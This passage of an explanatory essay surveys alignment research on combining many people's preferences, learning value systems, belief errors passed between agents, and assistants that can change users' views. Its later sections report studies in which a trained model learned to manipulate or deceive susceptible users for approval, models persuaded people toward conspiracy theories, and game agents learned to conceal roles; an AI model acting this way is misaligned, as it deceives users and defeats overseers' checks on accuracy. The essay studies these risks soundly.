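Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average satisfaction such methods can lose in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If each person supplies one comparison and makes noisily rational choices with β = 5, then for any method there is some population in which it achieves less than 40% of the best possible average. When developers also keep the model close to its original version, as they usually do, the worst-case loss from pooled training can be far larger and grows exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which instead looks for a policy whose answers people would not reject in favour of any other policy's, keeps the worst-case loss close to the theoretical minimum. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

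Asking each person for a second comparison can also help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but that two can under mild conditions.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Developers could also choose a voting rule deliberately. The table shows what four rules would do with the neighbours' rankings.

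| Rule | Closing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Borda counting | Ten | A near-copy of one option can change the winner |
| Most majority contests won | Midnight | Two neighbours get their last choice |
| Maximal lottery | Midnight | Two neighbours get their last choice |
| Follow one person picked at random | Midnight (60%) or ten (40%) | It never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice |

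*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists sensitivity to near-copies among the faults that pooled training inherits from Borda counting. Suppose the options also include "until 12 a.m.", which everyone ranks just below "until midnight". Each first choice now earns three points, and midnight beats ten o'clock by 11 points to 9. Language models produce many wordings of the same answer, so the result of training can depend on how many wordings of each answer are in the data.

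A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen, such that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. It picks midnight here because midnight beats both alternatives. Its advantage over a single set of scores appears when majority preferences form a cycle. If one friend ranks curry first, then pizza, then soup, a second ranks pizza, then soup, then curry, and a third ranks soup, then curry, then pizza, two of the three prefer curry to pizza, two prefer pizza to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. The group has no favourite even though each friend's ranking is consistent. The lottery gives each dinner a one-in-three chance, whereas a single set of scores has to put one of them first or produce a tie.

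### Separate models for people and groups

Another option is to model each user separately instead of combining their preferences, as an assistant that writes emails can do. But most users supply little data, so each model has to rely heavily on data from other users. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Separate models don't help with the courtyard either, because it can have only one closing time.

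A compromise is to find groups of people with similar values. Two papers from 2026 do this by first learning the values of individuals and then those of a whole society. Both represent an agent's value system as a set of weights. If R₁ and R₂ measure how well an action serves two values, and w₁ and w₂ are the agent's weights on those values, its reward is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first train a network for each value on thousands of pairs of action sequences, each labelled with how much better one sequence serves that value than the other. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on these values that best explain an agent's behaviour. In one test, with simulated firefighters who balanced good professional practice against saving lives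 at any cost, the method recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002.

The other test used simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai's roads. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also used less fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. The mistake would matter if the driver bought an electric car and the fastest route no longer used the least energy. The method also had access to each agent's whole policy, while with people it would have only a sample of their behaviour.

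*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to groups. Its algorithm asks agents which of two action sequences better serves each value and which they prefer overall. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best fit its answers, adjusts the weights, and trains a policy for each group. It then asks agents about new sequences that these policies produce. The table gives averages over ten runs.

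| Simulated society | Value systems present | Groups found | Members' preferences predicted correctly | Same, for an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 firefighters | 5 | 4 or 5 | 97% | 92% |
| 28 drivers | 14 | 4 to 6 | 91% | 89% |

With drivers, each group had to cover several value systems, and the group's weights wrongly predicted about 9% of a member's preferences. This error comes from grouping, and it may be larger with people, whose values don't necessarily take the form of fixed weights.

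Both papers also assume everyone roughly agrees on what each value means and disagrees only about how much it matters. The neighbours might all want the courtyard to be safe, but some might mean a locked gate and others a place with people around. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in multicultural societies. They have tested a related method on real data about one-off choices, but all the agents in these two papers were simulated.

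### When people gain by misleading the agent

In the assistance games described earlier, the person and the robot share one reward, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that assist several people and try to maximise the sum of their rewards, while each person cares only about their own reward.

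Suppose Maya wants the shared hall at 20 degrees and Leo wants it at 24. The agent lets each of them set the heating for a day, then uses the average. If both are honest, it chooses 22. But if Leo sets the heating to 28 on his day, the average is 24, which is what he wants. In Fickinger and colleagues' simulation, whether a person gained by exaggerating like this depended on what the other person wanted.

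The neighbours could do something similar. If two of the three who prefer midnight falsely rank ten o'clock last, the Borda scores become 6 for midnight, 5 for ten and 4 for eight, so midnight wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

Changing the rule doesn't solve this. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) applied a theorem by Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from several people. A rule that always makes honesty everyone's best strategy must allow only two outcomes, let one person decide, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. Following one person picked at random makes honesty the best strategy, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of such a rule.

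Fickinger and colleagues' own solution is to have the agent learn from choices whose consequences people must live with. Leo has to spend a day at 28 degrees to mislead the agent, and if he minds that enough, he will set the temperature he really wants. The researchers calculated that when three people voted on three options and the votes had no direct consequences, people could gain by misreporting in a third of cases. This fell to a ninth when each person's own choice mattered as much to them as the robot's. But people who rate a chatbot's answers dishonestly face no direct consequences, so developers lack this protection for much of the data they collect.

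### Agents that negotiate for people

Each person could instead have an agent that negotiates for them. Unlike a vote, negotiation can take account of reasons. But Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, list ways that negotiations between language models go wrong. The first agent to speak, or the most articulate, can have too much influence, and the group can settle on a wrong answer. They propose giving each stakeholder an agent that ranks the options, then combining the rankings with an explicit voting rule, but they have not yet tested this design. They also cite a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by a language model sometimes favoured marginalised groups, while voting tended to maximise the overall benefit.

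Negotiating agents may also stop representing the people they speak for. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites simulated political debates in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the underlying model's positions. In other simulations it cites, groups of language models converged more strongly than groups of people. Agreement between agents may therefore be weak evidence that the people would agree.

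Some methods are designed to favour agreement. *VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) infers the value weights of AI agents on a panel and gives more influence to those whose weights are close to the panel's average. Suppose three agents weight two values at 0.9 and 0.1, while two agents weight them at 0.1 and 0.9. If all five are equally accurate, the formula scores each member of the majority at 0.78 and each member of the minority at 0.60. This may be reasonable for the medical and mathematical questions with known answers on which the researchers tested it. If the agents represented people, the formula would penalise people for having unusual values.

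### When a belief about a person passes between agents

Disagreement is one problem when several agents serve people. Another is that the agents may share a wrong belief about one person. For example, agent 1 might book Ruth's flights while agent 2 books her hotels.

1. Ruth chooses a flight that is both the cheapest and the earliest. Her choice fits either motive equally well, but agent 1 concludes, with odds of 4 to 1, that she cares more about price than about time.
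2. Agent 1 tells agent 2 that Ruth probably wants the cheapest option. Agent 2 has no evidence of its own, so it adopts the same odds and records them in its profile of her.
3. Agent 1 later reads that profile and treats it as an independent observation. It multiplies the odds together and gets 16 to 1, or 94%.

This double counting occurs when agents exchange conclusions without their evidence, and it makes the mistake much harder to correct. Suppose Ruth next chooses an expensive early flight, which is five times as likely if she cares more about time than price. If agent 1 had read her first choice correctly, it would now give price a probability of only 17%. With the misreading alone, it would give price 44%, so it would now consider time the more likely motive. After the false confirmation, it still gives price 76%. If agent 2 has meanwhile offered her only cheap hotels, her bookings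 will seem to confirm the belief again.

In the experiments described so far, researchers never passed a belief about a real person's values from one agent to another and then asked the person whether it was still right. The closest evidence covers separate parts of this process. Çatal and colleagues produced false confirmation between agents searching for an object, and Cheng and colleagues showed that one language model can pass invented facts to another.

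There is also evidence that agents misread people's preferences in the first place. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested language-model agents with simulated users whose preferences were incomplete, impossible to satisfy or only became relevant during the task. All the models missed many preferences, and telling them to reason about their uncertainty did not improve the results. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models often fail to recognise when someone's stated preferences don't settle what to do. An agent may then act on a guess and present it as the user's wish. If a system that combines many people's preferences makes the same mistake, it can report a consensus that isn't in the data.

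Research on delegation is also relevant, but it measures behaviour rather than beliefs. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) cites findings that passing tasks through several agents increases undesirable behaviour and that agents can be disloyal to the user they represent. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports failures when agents with private goals try to agree on a joint plan, but its tasks were artificial.

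### Recording where a belief came from

The error with Ruth's flights suggests two safeguards. The first is to store every belief about a person with its source. Agent 1's note could read "Ruth chose the 6:40 flight, the cheapest and earliest of three; agent 1 inferred that she prefers low prices; Ruth has not confirmed this". Agent 2 could then see that the choice also fits a preference for early flights. When the belief came back to agent 1, agent 1 would recognise its own inference and not count it as new evidence. The note doesn't guarantee a better interpretation, though, because two copies of the same model may misread the same evidence in the same way.

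The second safeguard is to let Ruth see the note and correct it. She is the best source on what she wants, and one sentence from her could outweigh many ambiguous bookings. Her correction also has to reach agent 2 and change any conclusions it drew from the original belief, so the agents must record where their conclusions came from. Checking the note takes some of Ruth's time, and she may overlook a plausible mistake. Sharing the notes also exposes more of her private life to every agent that can read them. The studies above did not test either safeguard with real people.

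A belief is harder to correct when it is about a group. If the building's assistant tells other agents that "the neighbours want the courtyard to close at ten", no single neighbour can say whether that is right. The statement comes from applying Borda counting to five rankings, and another rule would have given midnight. If the assistant also passes on the individual rankings and the name of the rule, each neighbour can correct their own ranking, and all five can argue about the rule.

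## Do the models stay accurate when agents can change people's minds?

Letting people correct an agent's notes about them works only if their views are still their own. An agent that talks to people every day can change what they think. If developers reward it when its model of a person matches that person's views, it can earn the reward by improving the model or by changing the views.

### Two ways to reach agreement

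Suppose an assistant predicts each week whether Leo will say he supports a new tram line, and earns 1 point for each correct prediction. Leo is undecided, and if nobody influences him, he says yes 60% of the time. After the first week, the assistant can ask about his reasons, which would let it predict his next answer correctly 80% of the time. Or it can send him only favourable articles, after which he would say yes 95% of the time.

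| What the assistant does after week 1 | Expected points, week 1 | Expected points, week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Asks about his reasons | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Sends favourable articles | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

Sending the articles brings the assistant the most reward and makes its predictions the most accurate, so anyone who checked only their accuracy would approve. But the assistant hasn't tracked Leo's views, because it changed them itself. It doesn't need an opinion about trams to do this, and sending unfavourable articles would have brought more reward if they had made his answers even more predictable.

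Forecasters face the same problem when their forecasts can affect the outcome. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest score, on average, for reporting the probability it believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes that a forecast can't affect the outcome, an assumption that McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a forecast can affect the outcome.

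In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be exactly right. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster that gives a bank run probability p earns

2 × (the probability it gave to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²

An honest forecast of 10% scores 0.82 on average. But announcing that a run is certain makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.89, higher than any other forecast.

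Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an honest forecast that falls short of certainty almost never earns the highest score. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even honesty wouldn't be enough, because forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run are both honest and both earn 0.82, but the 90% forecast leads to a run nine times out of ten.

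### Which version of the person should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. It adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change both θ and the state of the world, and the reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ. The same event can therefore have different rewards under different θ, and a designer has to decide which θ to use.

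In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and 100 by a believer's. Five showings in a row total −500 by his original preferences and 500 by his final ones. If each showing counts by the preferences he has at the time, the total is 300, because the first is worth −100 and the other four are worth 100 each.

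Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a drawback in each:

| What the agent maximises | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Reward by the person's current preferences at each step | Changing the person pays if later rewards outweigh the initial cost |
| Reward by final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Reward by initial preferences | The agent may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
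| Reward by the preferences they would have had without the system | The agent can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still gain by influencing them |
| Reward by current preferences, without altering how they develop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Reward for the next step only | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
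| An outcome no worse than having no system, by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An agent that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can keep the person from moving on from those preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Serving initial preferences can also change a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the agent encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life.

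Current training methods roughly correspond to the two objectives that most directly reward influencing people. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks are rewarded according to the user's preferences at the time of each click. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to using final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it.

Planning less far ahead helps only with some kinds of influence. An assistant that optimized only this week's prediction would gain nothing by sending Leo articles. But clickbait works immediately, and a system has to plan further ahead to account for users eventually losing trust in it.

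We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is acceptable. A student who dreads a statistics course but later values it might give it the same ratings that Bob gives conspiracy theories, yet few people would object to the teacher's influence.

### Can training and conversation really do this?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on approval ratings from simulated users. Some users approved of answers that were bad for them, and the model learned to manipulate or deceive those users to earn approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to target them using cues about their character, while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

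Someone who checked a random sample of its conversations would therefore have seen mostly good behaviour. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Further safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiments used a 2024 model and simulated users, so they show what this incentive can produce but not how common such behaviour is in deployed assistants.

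A later study measured how much language models can change real people's beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

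| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the models could raise belief in a theory about as well as they could lower it. The instruction cut the increase by roughly two-thirds but barely changed the decrease. The increase shrank partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, sometimes arguing against it as it listed the facts. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when asked to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

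Some of the increase in belief remained under the accuracy instruction, which is a problem for anyone who relies on fact-checking. Costello and colleagues found that models could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

After the model with its safeguards removed had promoted a theory, a second conversation that corrected its false claims lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But this correction came immediately, and someone misled by an assistant at home may never get one.

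The study had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation. The researchers relied instead on earlier experiments, in which people who discussed an unrelated topic with an AI barely changed their beliefs. The study shows that models can change people's beliefs when instructed to persuade them, whereas the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned manipulation from its reward.

### Shaping beliefs to win a game

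In games, agents can earn more reward by changing what others believe, as the adversary with second-order beliefs did in Oguntola and colleagues' experiment. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents a method for games with secret roles. The agent estimates what each observer believes about its role and uses Bayes' rule to predict how its moves will change that belief. For example, a spy can lower suspicion by making moves that a loyal player would be more likely to make.

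During training, the algorithm calculates how changing the agent's policy would alter such beliefs over the next few moves, and favours changes that lead to beliefs associated with higher reward. The reward comes only from the game, so the agent may learn to hide its role from opponents or reveal it to allies.

In Avalon, a game in which two spies hide among five players, agents trained without belief shaping won 34% of games. Agents trained with an earlier method, which rewarded them for hiding their role at every step, won 24%. With the new method, agents won 42% when it looked three moves ahead, and 56% when it looked one move ahead but estimated separately what each observer could see. In a more complex visual game, looking three moves ahead raised the win rate from 10% to about 21%, though results varied widely between runs, and looking five moves ahead lowered it to 7%. Sane and colleagues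 had proved that errors in the estimated beliefs can accumulate over longer sequences.

All the opponents had trained alongside these agents, and none were people. The agents may therefore have learned to influence only these opponents. Still, they learned whether to conceal or reveal their role, even though they received no reward for deception.

### People also change on their own

A model of a person can go out of date without any influence from the agent. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants described a new experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

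Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, so the figure may not apply to other people. Some of the change may also be noise. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that people's answers can change between sessions even if their underlying preferences don't. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some people's moral choices changed because they came to consider fewer factors, which might reflect a change in values or less effort.

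Li and colleagues also tested whether language models notice such changes. They simulated six months of conversations in which users mentioned life events, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying how these had changed their preferences. The models then chose which of five replies best suited the user. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, 29% of wrong answers matched the old one, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly. On average, the models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The models therefore tended somewhat to rely on outdated preferences, but most of their errors had other causes.

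Newer models had the same difficulty. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58% when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points.

These studies do not show how often an agent should refresh its model of a person. As a rough guide, suppose someone has one new experience every two weeks, and each has an independent 17.5% chance of changing several related preferences. After twelve weeks, the chance that at least one experience has changed such preferences is 1 − 0.825⁶, or about 68%. But discarding the whole model every three months would also lose much that was still accurate. In the user histories that *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed, 77% of interests kept recurring and 13% faded. Asking people about the affected preferences after a major event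 probably makes more sense than refreshing everything on a fixed schedule.

### Rewarding accuracy about views the agent could not influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues proposed that an agent should learn its goal only from facts it can't change. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child earns more by asking the mother. If both would say "doctor", the child does better not to ask, because an undecided child gives each goal half weight and goes into banking for an expected reward of 5.

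An agent can still manipulate which goal it receives even if it can't shift the result on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange for its goal to be that the other side wins. A win for White and a win for Black are still equally likely to be its goal, but the agent can now achieve either one by losing on purpose.

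Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual, such as the goal people would have written down if they had never switched the agent on. Similarly, Leo's assistant could earn points for predicting what he would have said without its articles, so it would gain nothing by sending them. But nobody can observe what Leo would have said, so someone has to estimate it with a model of how his views would have developed. This rule would also give Ruth's assistant the wrong standard after it told her the pharmacy had closed, because without the assistant she would still think it was open.

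Another approach is to change how agents are rewarded for predictions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes rules that remove the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes, in a model that includes audits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several predictors compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. These methods only change the reward for predictions, so they would not stop an agent from changing people's views for some other reason.

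### Making observation more valuable than influence

The shared value prior is an assumption, built into an agent, that all people have similar values. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an undated summary of work in progress, illustrates this prior with two people who each have an AI agent that makes vaccines. They may prefer different mixes of two vaccine types. One person's agent can prevent the other person from stating her preference, which changes what her own agent learns to make.

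If the first agent assumes that both people want similar things, her statement is also evidence about what its own user wants, and silencing her would lose that evidence. Suppose silencing her is worth 3 points to the agent, while hearing her is worth 5 because the agent is still unsure what its user wants. The agent will then let her speak. But once it is nearly certain what its user wants, hearing her may be worth only 1 point, and silencing her becomes the better choice for the agent.

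The author acknowledges this weakness and says the assumption may be false. The neighbours who disagreed about the courtyard, for example, did not all want the same thing. A commenter adds that an agent with many people to learn from could manipulate some of them and still learn from the others. The proposal protects people from other people's agents, but Leo's problem was with his own assistant.

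The same summary also proves that an observer can learn nothing about a person's values from her behaviour if someone else can manipulate her into any behaviour and doesn't care which people behave in which way. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't rule it out.

### Asking people, and comparing them with others

The effect of one added sentence in Li and colleagues' tests suggests that asking people directly is a good way to detect ordinary drift. But the agent has to trust people's reports and assume that it hasn't already influenced them. Bob, for example, would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories once he believed them. Asking Leo before the assistant sends him anything avoids this problem, but his answer will eventually go out of date.

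A comparison group can show how views develop without the system. If researchers randomly give the assistant to half of a large group and support for the tram ends up at 75% among users and 60% among everyone else, the assistant has probably raised support by about 15 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show whether people would endorse that influence.

Averages can also hide influence. If the assistant pushes half its users towards yes and half towards no, average support may stay the same even though everyone has become easier to predict. If it raises support by 40 points among a susceptible 2% of users, the average rises by only 0.8 points. So researchers would need to compare the spread of views as well as the average, and look separately at people who might be susceptible. They would also need a comparison group that the assistant hasn't influenced indirectly, which is hard to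 find once most people use it or talk to someone who does.
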